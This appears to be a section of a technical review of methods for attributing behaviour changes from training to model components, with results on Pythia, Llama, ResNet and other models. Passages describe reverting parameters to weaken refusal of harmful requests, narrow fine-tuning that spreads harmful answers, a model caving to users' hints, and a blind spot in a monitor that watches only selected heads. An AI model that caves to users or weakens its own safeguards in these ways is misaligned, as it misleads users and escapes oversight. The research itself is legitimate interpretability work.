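Training can also remove a behaviour. Suppose a harmful answer has strength $uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are two weights in sequence that both go from 1 before training to 0 afterwards. Let $a=1-u$ and $b=1-v$ measure how far each weight has moved. The amount of suppression is then $1-uv=a+b-ab$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this function as an example of redundancy.

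On the straight path, each parameter again receives an attribution of ½. But restoring just one weight to its old value no longer has an effect, because the other trained weight still blocks the harmful answer. Transplanting either trained weight alone is also enough to block it.

| Behaviour score | Straight-path credit, each | Reversion, each | Transplant, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
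| $ab$ | ½ | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| $a+b-ab$ | ½ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The credits alone do not determine whether undoing one update would remove the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged. The last column is the interaction term from the discussion of causal tests, which equals reversion minus transplant. A single number per component can match both interventions only if the interaction is zero.

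Large models contain redundant groups too. Ji and colleagues studied the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B on a task that requires closing nested brackets in the right order. Removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

An attribution score also has to match the type of ablation it is compared with, because an ablation's effect depends on what replaces the component's output. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, intervened on each of the 604 connection types in a network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system. A gradient score designed to predict the effect of replacing a connection's signal with its average had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects of that replacement. A score designed for setting the signal to zero had a correlation of only 0.126 with those effects. A score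 that ranks connections poorly because it was built for a different intervention can still produce a useful shortlist. The mismatched score separated high-effect connections from the rest at 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.970 for the matched score.

### Shapley and Aumann–Shapley credit

Game theorists met the same problem when they asked how people who share a service should split its cost. Their best-known answer, the *Shapley value*, charges each participant the change in cost when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. Applying it to components means starting from the old model and installing the trained weights one component at a time.

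With two components, each is added either first, which is a transplant, or last, which amounts to a reversion. The Shapley value is the average of the two effects, which is ½ in every row of the last table. With three components, the transplant and the reversion each count for one third of the average, and the two cases in between count for one sixth each. With 144 components, the transplant and the reversion together count for only 1/72, and the rest comes from hybrid models that combine old and new weights in other ways.

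The *Aumann–Shapley* value is the continuous version of the Shapley value. It raises all components together in tiny steps instead of adding each one whole. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, for input features, the Aumann–Shapley formula is the same as the integrated gradients formula, so straight-line attribution for parameters is their Aumann–Shapley credit.

Straight-line attribution and the Shapley value agree on products such as $ab$ but not in general. Suppose $B=abc$, where component X contains $a$ and component Y contains $b$ and $c$. Straight-line attribution gives each parameter a third, so X receives ⅓ and Y receives ⅔. The Shapley value treats X and Y as indivisible, and because the behaviour needs both, each receives ½. If the researcher splits Y into $b$ and $c$, X's Shapley value drops to ⅓ although X hasn't changed. Its straight-line score stays at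 ⅓, which is an advantage when researchers partly choose where components begin and end.

Computing the Shapley value requires only models in which each component is entirely old or entirely new, but there are many of them. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) gives the number of differences to compute as $d\,2^{d-1}$ for $d$ features. That is 12 differences for three components and more than $10^{45}$ for 144.

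The Shapley value is attractive partly because it is the only rule with a certain set of reasonable properties. For example, the shares add up to the total, and a participant who never makes a difference gets no share. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness still leaves several possible attributions, because researchers can switch a feature off in different ways and each leads to a different Shapley value. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. One common version of the Shapley value gave the ignored inputs nonzero credit, while a version that replaces each input with a baseline value gave them none.

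Switching off training for a component could mean restoring its old weights, or freezing it and retraining the rest. Both give valid Shapley values, but the first divides the difference between two existing models, while the second compares the outcomes of different training runs.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on what attribution scores can reveal. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

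- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Suppose a model has one feature, which moves from a baseline of 0 to 1. The outputs of the models $B=x$ and $B=4x-3x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in each. But at $x=1$, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −2. The score therefore doesn't determine whether increasing the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

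Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and any score, they construct a model that has both. The construction requires the baseline to include values outside that neighbourhood, and the model class to contain the piecewise linear functions it uses. Therefore, no test based on the scores can guarantee a higher rate of true positives than of false positives, and in the worst case such a test does no better than guessing.

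Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

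Only part of the theorem carries over from input features to parameters. With the old parameters as the baseline, straight-line attribution is complete and linear, and so is LCA for any given path. But the proof relies on a choice among many functions of the features, and there is only one function from parameters to behaviour once the architecture, the prompts and the behaviour measure are fixed. The theorem also concerns changes near the current value, whereas a reversion goes all the way back to the baseline.

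The two-parameter examples $ab$ and $1-uv$ both describe tiny networks. They have equal straight-line credits but opposite reversion results, so no rule can work out reversion effects from straight-line credits alone in every network. How often these credits are misleading in large models is an empirical question.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient at a point correctly identifies which features matter there, provided the changes are small enough. One gradient at the trained checkpoint is therefore a better guide than the whole path integral to what a slight adjustment to the trained weights would do.

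Their general advice is to define the task precisely and then use a method that solves it directly. Arora and colleagues reply that Matryoshka attribution does this by intervening on components to learn its scores. They add that the theorem doesn't apply to it, because only the order of the scores matters and they need not sum to a particular total. The reply is sound, but a ranking optimised for one test may do badly on another. Optimisation also can't produce a meaningful order when components contribute equally. With $B=ab$, for example, keeping only one of the two updates gives zero whichever one it is, so neither parameter deserves to rank above the other.

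### Freezing a layer that raised the loss

A positive LCA total means that a component's movement raised the loss during training. It is tempting to conclude that training would have gone better if the component had stayed still. Let $s_d$ be the total of component $d$ in the normal run and $s'_d$ its total in a second run that starts from the same weights but freezes component $c$. Because the scores in each run add up to the change in loss,

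$$L_T^{\text{frozen}}-L_T=-s_c+\sum_{d\neq c}(s'_d-s_d).$$

The first term is the improvement the attribution suggests. The second is *compensation*, the change in what all the other components contribute. Scores from the normal run contain no information about compensation.

Lan and colleagues froze layers of ResNet-20, the photograph classifier in which the first and last layers had positive totals. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from hurting, but the other layers, especially the next two, helped less. These effects roughly cancelled, and the final training loss was no better. Freezing the last layer also made the neighbouring layers help less, but this loss of help was smaller than the harm removed. Over ten runs, training and test loss both improved (p < 0.001). Giving the last layer a tenth of the normal learning rate had a similar effect.

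In AllCNN, another photograph classifier, the last layer also had a positive total, but freezing it made the final loss worse. Across these examples, freezing a layer with a positive total left the final loss unchanged, improved it or made it worse.

Training compensates for a removed feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a simplified, fully trained model that loses one feature, which had entered its output with weight $\beta$. For squared loss, the removal raises the loss by $\beta^2/2$ and changes the gradient from zero to a value proportional to $\beta$. The next training step therefore begins to rebuild the feature through whatever paths remain, with a stronger push for more important features.

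### Why a layer can keep raising the loss

Noise alone cannot explain why a whole layer would raise the loss, because a random batch's gradient matches the full-data gradient on average, so small steps based on it should lower the loss on average. Lan and colleagues propose that the last layer lags behind the others in phase.

The loss valley that each parameter swings across changes shape as the other parameters move. Suppose a parameter climbs one side and raises the loss by 0.5. Moving straight back would lower the loss by the same amount, but if the other layers adjust first and flatten that side, the return might lower it by only 0.3. Each such round trip adds 0.2 to the parameter's harmful score, even though the parameter ends up where it began. A layer that always reacts later than the others would keep accumulating harmful score this way.

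In the momentum test described earlier, the last layer began to help as Lan and colleagues shortened its delay, which supports this explanation. But lower momentum usually also means smaller steps, here by a factor of up to ten, so the test changed both the delay and the step size. In the learning-rate experiment, cutting the last layer's learning rate tenfold gave scores much like those from freezing it. Removing the delay, by contrast, made the layer strongly helpful, so smaller steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

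### When a component's role changes but its weights do not

Training can also change a component's effect on the output by changing other components. Let the output be $v\,w\,x$, where $w$ belongs to an early component and $v$ to a later one. Suppose $w$ stays at 1 while training raises $v$ from 0 to 1. Removing the early component has no effect before training, but afterwards it sets the output to zero. The early component's update is zero, so its attribution, reversion and transplant scores are also zero. The ablation result differs from these scores, although all of them are correct.

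Ji and colleagues tried to measure how much of this happens in Pythia-1B. For each component, they computed the *Fisher trace*, which indicates how strongly the model's predictions respond to small random changes in that component's weights. The trace depends on the component's own weights, the earlier layers that supply its input, and the later layers that use its output.

The experiment used 28 checkpoints, which form 27 neighbouring pairs. Each pair was tested with all eight combinations of old and new weights for three groups: the component itself, everything before its layer, and everything else. Shapley values were then used to divide the change in the trace among the groups. With 33 components, this gave 891 cases, and the change exceeded 5% in 615 of them. The table shows the share of the attributed change in those 615 cases.

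| Source of the change | Share |
|---|---|
| Later layers and the rest of the component's own layer | 0.44 |
| Earlier layers | 0.35 |
| The component's own weights | 0.21 |

The effect of the component's own weights had the same sign as the overall change in only 49% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Attention heads depended most on what came after them, and MLPs on what came before. Late in training the traces rose. The earlier layers accounted for the whole rise, and the components' own updates alone would have lowered the traces.

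The exact shares should be treated with caution because the groups interacted strongly. When Ji and colleagues replaced one group at a time, the sum of the separate effects differed from the total by 38% of the attributed amount, so a different rule for dividing the interactions among the groups could give different shares. Some hybrids also combined weights from checkpoints 6,000 steps apart, and this mismatch shifted their loss by up to 0.2 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss.

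The Fisher trace is also only loosely related to a component's causal role. After adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step, changes in the trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's own ablation effect. The correlation with the typical ablation effect across all components was almost the same, at 0.50, so the trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. The study supports the claim that a component's sensitivity often changes for reasons outside its own weights, but it doesn't measure how often causal roles change in that way. It also covers only one model and one artificial task.

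### What only the path records

A path attribution can be useful even when it disagrees with interventions on the finished model, because the path contains information that the finished model no longer has. In the earlier three-stage example, $a$ lowered the loss, $b$ took over its role, and $a$ returned to 0. Because $a$ started and ended at 0, reverting or ablating it changes nothing. Only a record of the training run shows that $a$ lowered the loss before $b$ took over.

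ResNet-20's first layer helped for the first few hundred steps and then increasingly hurt, which can't be seen from its final weights or its overall total. Lan and colleagues present LCA as a tool for tracking such changes, in contrast to methods that examine only the end result of training. Someone who wants to know when a model began to refuse certain requests, and whether one component learned to do so before another took over, needs a record of how contributions changed during training.

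The record was also useful for understanding the last layer. Resetting that layer to random values in the finished ResNet-20 would probably have ruined the classifier, because the other layers had adapted to the trained version. A researcher could easily have concluded that the layer's training was essential. Its positive LCA total suggested instead that its movement had hurt training, and freezing the layer from the start confirmed that the network did better without that movement. However, the total could only suggest that freezing the layer would help, and in AllCNN that suggestion was wrong.

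## How far the rankings differ in published comparisons

Theory shows that gradient scores and interventions can disagree, but how much they disagree in large models has to be measured. Two studies of language models scored a training update with gradients and then intervened on the same kind of component, and their results suggest rather different levels of disagreement. Sun and colleagues found that quick gradient scores recovered about two thirds of the attention heads that ranked highest under exact weight transplants. Arora and colleagues found that reverting the weights selected by a gradient ranking removed most of a small model's arithmetic ability, while reverting those selected by a ranking learned through interventions did not.

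### First-order scores against exact transplants

Sun and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They studied six kinds of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. The six include answering entirely in capital letters and answering without commas.

Instead of scoring the text, they measured an internal sign that the model had registered the instruction.

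1. They ran the instruction-tuned model on each prompt with and without the instruction and recorded the residual stream at a fixed position.
2. They averaged the differences to get a direction $v$ for that instruction.
3. They repeated this for different layers and chose the one where adding the direction to the base model best restored the instructed behaviour.
4. They defined the behaviour measure $M$ as the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and $v$.

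They scored each transplant by the share of the gap between the two models that it closed, averaged over prompts. This is the sufficiency formula given earlier, with $M$ in place of accuracy. The first-order score has the same denominator, but its numerator is the gradient at the base model times the update. The table shows how many of the highest-ranked components the two methods shared, and how long each took on three consumer graphics cards.

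| Model | Top components compared | Shared | Time, exact | Time, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 20 heads | 66.0% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 8B | 20 heads | 67.5% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 13B | 20 heads | 66.0% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 3B | 1,000 neurons | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| 8B | 1,000 neurons | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| 13B | 1,000 neurons | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

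An appendix to the paper describes the second comparison as covering the top ten MLP layers, not the top 1,000 neurons, but the run times are much more consistent with neurons. The 3B model has 229,376 neurons, so 25 hours is about 0.4 seconds per neuron, close to the 0.6 seconds per head.

All six overlaps are far above chance. The 3B model has 672 heads, so two random lists of 20 would overlap by about 3% on average. Excluding heads after the chosen layer, which can't affect the measure, raises this to only about 5%. For neurons, chance overlap is below 1% in all three models.

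Still, predicting a transplant is about the easiest test for a first-order score, because the transplant starts from the old model, where the gradient is computed, and changes only one component. The linearization error therefore includes that component's own curvature but no cross terms between components. A neuron's contribution is roughly a product of three factors, one for each of the weight vectors that Sun and colleagues transplant together. If each factor grows by 1%, the first-order estimate is 3% growth and the true growth is 3.03%. If each grows by 20%, the estimate is 60% and the true growth is 72.8%. The estimate should be good when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, yet it missed about a third of the top heads. Reversions are a harder test because every other component's update also affects the result.

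Some of the misses may be harmless. If the 20th and 21st heads have almost the same effect, swapping them lowers the overlap by five percentage points without changing anyone's view of the model. A head dropping from third place to three-hundredth would matter a great deal, but it would lower the overlap by the same amount.

The exact scores may also contain numerical noise. The reported memory use of about 14 gigabytes for a pair of 3B models suggests that the weights were in a 16-bit format. A single neuron among hundreds of thousands changes the measure very little, so rounding could change the order of such small effects. Rounding would matter more in larger models, where each neuron usually contributes less.

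### Whether agreement falls with finer components

The two methods agreed more about neurons than about heads in the 3B model, but more about heads in the 8B and 13B models. These results don't show a consistent effect of component size.

At least some of the fall from 80% to 49% for neurons comes from the fixed length of the lists, rather than from gradient scores getting worse as models grow. The lists stayed at 1,000 neurons while the number of neurons rose to 552,960, so they covered the top 0.44% in the smallest model and the top 0.18% in the largest. A more selective list is usually harder to match. The overlap rose relative to chance, from about 180 times the chance level to about 270 times. The three models also come from different generations of Llama, so they differ in more than size.

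The comparison would be fairer if the lists covered the same share of components. In the 3B model, the 20 heads were 3% of all heads, about seven times the share covered by the 1,000 neurons. A list of the top 3% of neurons would contain nearly 7,000.

Sun and colleagues recommend the first-order score for choosing candidates, which they then test with exact transplants. In the 13B model, a shortlist of 1,000 neurons would miss about half of the true top 1,000. A longer shortlist is practical, since testing 5,000 neurons exactly would take under five hours instead of 20 days, but the published overlaps don't show how many of the missing neurons it would include.

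### Activation patching finds other components

Sun and colleagues also compared weight transplants with activation patching from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. Both tests are exact interventions and use the same measure. On the capital-letters task, activation patching favoured heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight transplants favoured neurons in the early layers.

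Further interventions suggest an explanation. Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons chosen by weight transplants reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons hold much of the change that training made, and that the middle heads collect the resulting signal and pass it on. This fits the earlier point that a patched output includes changes from earlier layers as well as the component's own update.

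If this account is right, the early neurons should feed the middle heads. To check, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and looked for the neurons that feed each one. They scored each neuron by gradient times update, using the head's input as the target. In the three models, weight transplants had also picked 34% to 37% of the neurons found this way. For the best-matching head, the overlap was 54% to 57%.

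These overlaps are again far above chance, but that may simply be because both lists favour large updates. A neuron whose weights hardly moved can't rank high on either list. Comparing both with a third list, ranked by update size alone, would show how much of the overlap this explains.

How accurate a training attribution appears therefore depends heavily on which causal test it is compared with. The first-order scores agreed fairly well with the intervention they were designed to estimate, but a researcher who compared them only with activation patching could easily have concluded that they were wrong.

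Ablating a relatively small set of the early neurons also made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scores for individual neurons could not predict this group effect.

### Learning a ranking through interventions

Arora and colleagues address this problem by learning the ranking from interventions on many components at once. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, gives each component a score $s_i$ and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. When it compares two checkpoints, the components are mostly rows of weight matrices.

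1. Choose a random number $k$, the budget of components to take from the second checkpoint.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 using $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{-(s_i+c)})$, where the constant $c$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Build a blended model in which each component is a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the way from the first checkpoint to the second.
4. Run the blended model, measure the loss or reward, and adjust the scores to improve it.

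If three components score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget but the order stays the same, so the best 100 components are always among the best 200. After training, the researcher can cut the list at any length and test that set with whole components instead of blends.

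The method has a close mathematical connection to straight-line attribution. All the scores start at zero, so every component has the same weight in the first step and the blended model lies on the straight line between the checkpoints. Let $a_i(t)$ be component $i$'s update multiplied by the gradient of the desired quantity at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and let $\bar a(t)$ be the average of $a_i(t)$ over components. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are approximately proportional to

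$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big[a_i(t)-\bar a(t)\big]\,dt .$$

Subtracting the average doesn't change the order, so the first step gives a straight-line ranking in which the middle of the line counts most and the ends don't count at all. With Adam, the optimiser Arora and colleagues used in their experiments on weights, the first step keeps little more than the sign of each term.

Later steps move off the line, with high-scoring components close to their values in the second checkpoint and the others still close to the first. The gradients come from hybrids similar to those in the final test, so the scores can reflect interactions that straight-line attribution averages over.

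### A learned ranking against expected gradients

Arora and colleagues compared their method with *expected gradients* on instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Expected gradients is a form of straight-line attribution that evaluates the gradient at a random point on the line for each example, instead of at evenly spaced points. They used each method to select 2% of the parameters in the smaller model and 1% in the larger, and reset those parameters to their values in the base model. Resetting either selection weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests.

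They then measured what else had changed, using GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

| Model | Parameters set back | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 29.5 | 48.6 | 43.6 |
| 1B | Chosen by learned ranking | 28.5 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| 1B | Chosen by expected gradients | 10.5 | 35.1 | 32.6 |
| 8B | None | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
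| 8B | Chosen by learned ranking | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 8B | Chosen by expected gradients | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |

In the 1B model, resetting the 2% of parameters selected by expected gradients lowered the GSM8K score by 19 points. The base model scores 5.0, so this removed more than three quarters of the instruction-tuned model's advantage over it. Resetting the learned selection lowered the score by one point, well within the reported uncertainty of about three points.

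In the 8B model, the gap on GSM8K was only three points, which could be chance. On IFEval, it was 24 points, far beyond the uncertainty of about two points. If Arora and colleagues had measured only mathematics, the two rankings would have looked almost equally good in the larger model.

A possible reason is that some weights affect the target behaviour because they affect nearly everything the model does. These weights have large gradients for the target measure, so a gradient ranking scores them highly. Neither ranking had access to the other benchmarks, but the blended models used to train the learned ranking had to produce usable answers. It may therefore have learned to avoid weights that damage the model generally. The published scores don't test this explanation.

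The comparison shows that the choice of ranking method can have large practical consequences, even when the update and the loss are the same. It is weaker evidence of how far gradient scores differ from causal contribution. Both selections contain thousands of components, so the result doesn't show how many components the lists share, or whether either list matches the effects of reverting one component at a time. The learned ranking also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of interventions used in the final test.

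### A toy network that separates single and joint effects

In one of their smaller experiments, Arora and colleagues directly distinguish single effects from joint effects. They trained a network to map 128 inputs to 128 outputs through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. Multiplying the two weight matrices gives 16,384 input-to-output weights. Some of these are useful, and others are *interference weights*, which exist because many inputs have to share the same 16 numbers.

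The researchers removed each weight alone to measure its effect on the loss. Expected gradients and the learned rankings both found the weights with the largest single effects almost perfectly. The researchers then kept only the highest-ranked weights. The learned ranking trained with Adam did best in this test. It also ordered the interference weights by how helpful they were, which expected gradients did poorly. For some numbers of weights kept, the loss was lower than the full network's.

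A path-based gradient score can therefore agree with interventions on single components and still be a poor basis for choosing which set of components to keep. The experiment set weights to zero in a tiny trained network and did not undo a training update. But it shows why the gradient scores might have done well in Sun and colleagues' test, which changed one component at a time, and badly in the test on benchmarks, which changed a whole set.

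Arora and colleagues also applied their method to models they had fine-tuned on narrow datasets. Some of these datasets had side effects. For example, a model trained to give misleading medical advice may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The top 0.1% of the update recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples, and less than 1% was enough to restore the behaviour the data taught. Restoring the side effects usually took a larger part of the update, though this varied by task and model.

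In this experiment the scores came from the training loss. A component that matters little for the loss can still be necessary for a side effect, so the components responsible for an unwanted behaviour may rank low.

### How much a layer changed

Researchers often compare causal importance with the amount of change, which is easier to compute than a gradient score. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained for reasoning.

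The researchers recorded activations at 11 points in every layer and measured how similar the activations were for each pair of points. From these similarities they calculated a coordinate for every point, so that points with similar activations had similar coordinates. A layer's *displacement* is how far its average coordinate moved between the base model and a trained one. Neuroscientists call such a coordinate a gradient, but it is unrelated to the gradient of a loss.

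Displacement was almost unrelated to how much a layer's weights had changed, with a median Spearman correlation of −0.014 across twelve comparisons. To test which was the better guide for an intervention, Lee and colleagues copied a block of neighbouring layers from each reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model, choosing the block by either displacement or weight change. The block chosen by displacement gave higher average accuracy in all 18 combinations of six models and three mathematics tests. It raised accuracy over the unmodified model by 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points on the three tests.

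The 18 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all of them use the same six blocks. When Lee and colleagues compared the chosen block with the average of other positions, the 95% interval for its lead included zero in 10 of the 18 cases. The blocks went into an instruction-tuned model, not the base model that the reasoning training had started from, so their effect also depends on how well the two kinds of training combine.

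Even so, the result is good evidence that the layers whose weights changed most are not necessarily the most useful to transplant. It is not evidence against training attributions, which Lee and colleagues did not compute and which depend on sensitivity as well as weight change.

In an additional experiment that did use a model and its direct parent, Lee and colleagues transplanted layers 13 to 18 of a medical Llama model into the instruction-tuned model it came from. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. When they reverted the same layers in the medical model, accuracy rose by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.3 to 3.0). As in the chart-reading CLIP model, the update to these layers was largely sufficient for the improvement but not necessary.

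### Changed activations and important connections

As mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found that the layers that change most are often not the most important ones. They measured change in activations rather than weights, fine-tuning four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To measure importance, they used *edge attribution patching*, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, and added up the scores of the top 400 connections in each layer.

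Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were more spread out. The largest changes in internal representations came in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

When Li and colleagues checked these gradient estimates with real interventions, patching the top connections reduced performance much more than patching the same number of random ones. This supports the list as a whole, but it doesn't show that the order within it is right or that each layer's total is accurate.

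Li and colleagues estimated how stable such rankings are. Edge attribution patching needs a corrupted version of each prompt, which they made by replacing key words with a mask token. When they used other replacement tokens, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.71 to 0.72, so a minor change in the set-up noticeably changed the ranking. A correlation of 0.7 between an attribution and a causal test could therefore look like moderate disagreement when it is about as much agreement as the attribution's stability allows.

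Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task tended to harm another task more when the two shared many important components. When they froze the shared components and fine-tuned the remaining parameters on the first task, they recovered part of the lost performance on the second. The important components can therefore be used to identify where training is likely to do damage, but not where it makes the largest changes.

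### Gradient scores for activations

Arora and colleagues tested many gradient methods on activations, using 12 task-model combinations from a public benchmark. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned method did but disagreed with it about MLP blocks. Expected gradients and directly patching one component at a time both gave rankings similar to the learned method's. Averaging gradients along the line, as expected gradients does, therefore seems to help most with MLP blocks.

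One head in GPT-2 small was an exception. Earlier work had identified it as part of the mechanism for choosing the right name in the drink-giving sentences, and the learned ranking placed it high. Expected gradients (a gradient score) and direct patching (a causal test) both placed it among the lowest components, though it seems to matter when many others are changed at the same time. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if both miss the same components.

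We can't use results for activations, including the sharp contrast between the two robot-control models described earlier, to estimate the error rate of scores computed from weight updates. Activations can differ greatly between two prompts, but fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so the linearization error could be much smaller for weights.

### How much the direct evidence supports

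There is little direct evidence. Sun and colleagues measured overlaps for one family of models, one broad kind of behaviour and one intervention, the transplant. They studied only six kinds of instruction because the others did not give a clear enough internal direction, so the results may not extend to behaviours that lack one. Arora and colleagues' benchmark results come from tests of whole sets on two models.

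Neither study compares a path attribution with the effect of reverting single components. This gap matters because theory predicts that the two can disagree even when the attribution is exact. The freezing experiments on ResNet-20 come closer, but they test whole layers of a small image classifier, and freezing a layer lets the others adapt.

It is also unclear whether the disagreements exceed ordinary noise. Noise from the choice of prompts seems modest in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their maps of important components stopped changing noticeably after about 50 prompts, and looked much the same when the researchers reused the prompts that had defined the direction $v$. The top 20 could still change even when the map looks stable, though. Each comparison also uses only one trained model of each size, so it can't show how much the rankings vary between training runs. If retraining with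 a different random seed changed a third of the top heads under exact transplants, then an overlap of two thirds between methods would be no worse than the overlap between training runs.

Filling these gaps would take little compute, at least for attention heads. Exact transplants of every head in the 3B model took about six minutes, and reversions should take about as long. A straight-line attribution with 16 points would take about a minute. Repeating all three on models trained with several seeds would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but most of the compute would go to the extra training runs.

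## What interventions show about where alignment training acts

Tracing a behaviour to a few attention heads with a causal test does not show that training produced the behaviour by changing those heads. Researchers can check this by intervening on the model both before and after alignment training and comparing the results. In the studies so far, the behaviour usually depends on components that the earlier model already used. Few of these studies test which components' weights had to change. In the most direct test, restoring the important heads' old weights made almost no difference.

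### Restoring the heads that carry caving

That study is *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which examines models that give up an answer when the prompt hints at another. The hint, or *cue*, might be a user's remark that the answer is probably B. *Caving* means choosing the option the cue names.

The researchers first looked for the heads that caving depends on. They collected multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but wrongly with it. Then they patched in the outputs that selected heads produce without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight heads together restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers, pooled over four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. Qwen-2.5-14B relied on more heads, and its top eight restored only 44%.

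The next test moved weights instead of outputs. It used Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which is the Llama-3.1-8B base model after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. The researchers chose three *reader* heads, which mostly attend to the letter of the suggested option, and three *writer* heads, whose outputs strongly affect the answer. They reset the query and output weights of these heads to the base model's values and tested the resulting model on 400 questions.

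The fine-tuned model chose the suggested option on 80% of the questions. With the old weights restored in the readers, the writers or both, the rate was 81% to 82%. Restoring one whole attention layer gave results in the same range, and restoring the heads' key and value weights made no real difference. Sampling error on 400 questions is about two percentage points, so these results show no sign of an effect. In Gemma-2-2b, caving fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%, but the researchers had chosen questions on which the tuned model always caved, so the rate could not rise.

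The updates to these heads were therefore not necessary for caving. They may still have been sufficient, as with the attention weights in the chart-reading CLIP model, if other updates had the same effect. Transplanting the tuned heads into the base model would normally test this. But in the chat format, the Llama base model answers only 3% of these questions correctly even without a cue, so the researchers treat the transplant result as weak evidence.

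### Moving the early layers

A second experiment showed that copying weights can change caving in this set-up. The researchers copied the fine-tuned weights of the earliest layers into the base model and tested it on 320 questions in the chat format.

| Model | Chose the suggested option | Correct without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 3% |
| Base with tuned MLPs in layers 0 and 1 | 57% | 22% |
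| Base with all of layers 0 to 11 tuned | 90% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 74% |

Two of the model's 32 MLP layers closed 61% of the gap in caving between the base and fine-tuned models. Caving in this table counts every question on which the model chose the suggested option, including questions it also got wrong without the cue, so the 61% doesn't measure a tendency to give up correct answers. The model with two tuned MLPs was right on 22% of questions without the cue, so at most 22 of every 57 caving answers can be correct answers that it gave up. Much of the effect may be that the model had learned to answer questions in the chat format.

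Other results support this explanation. On matched questions presented as plain text, which base models can process, the Llama base model caved 75% of the time, compared with 58% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. In this format, tuning significantly lowered caving in four of six models and raised it in one. The apparent increase in the chat format came largely from base models that rarely answered correctly in that format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to give up.

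After only 50 optimisation steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the Llama base model caved on 86% to 94% of the test questions in the chat format. Much of this new caving depended on the same top eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's instruction-tuned model. Replacing those heads' outputs undid 54% to 73% of the switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

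The researchers also produced caving without changing any weights. They measured the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at layer 12, which comes before all six readers and writers, and added it to the base model's activations. Caving rose from 18% to 87%, above the fine-tuned model's 78% on the same questions. Adding a random direction left caving at 18%. So changing the heads' input was enough to make them act on the cue.

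These results fit a simple account in which fine-tuning changed the output of the early layers, and attention heads that already existed turned that change into caving. Nobody has reported restoring the first two MLPs to their original weights in the fine-tuned model, so the evidence shows that their updates were partly sufficient for caving but doesn't show that they were necessary.

### What a monitor of the important heads would miss

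Suppose a developer has identified these six heads and watches only their weights during fine-tuning. The model begins to cave in the chat format because of changes in the early MLPs. Even an exact training attribution for the six heads would leave out the MLPs' contribution. The developer could detect the omission from the completeness gap only by also measuring the total change in caving.

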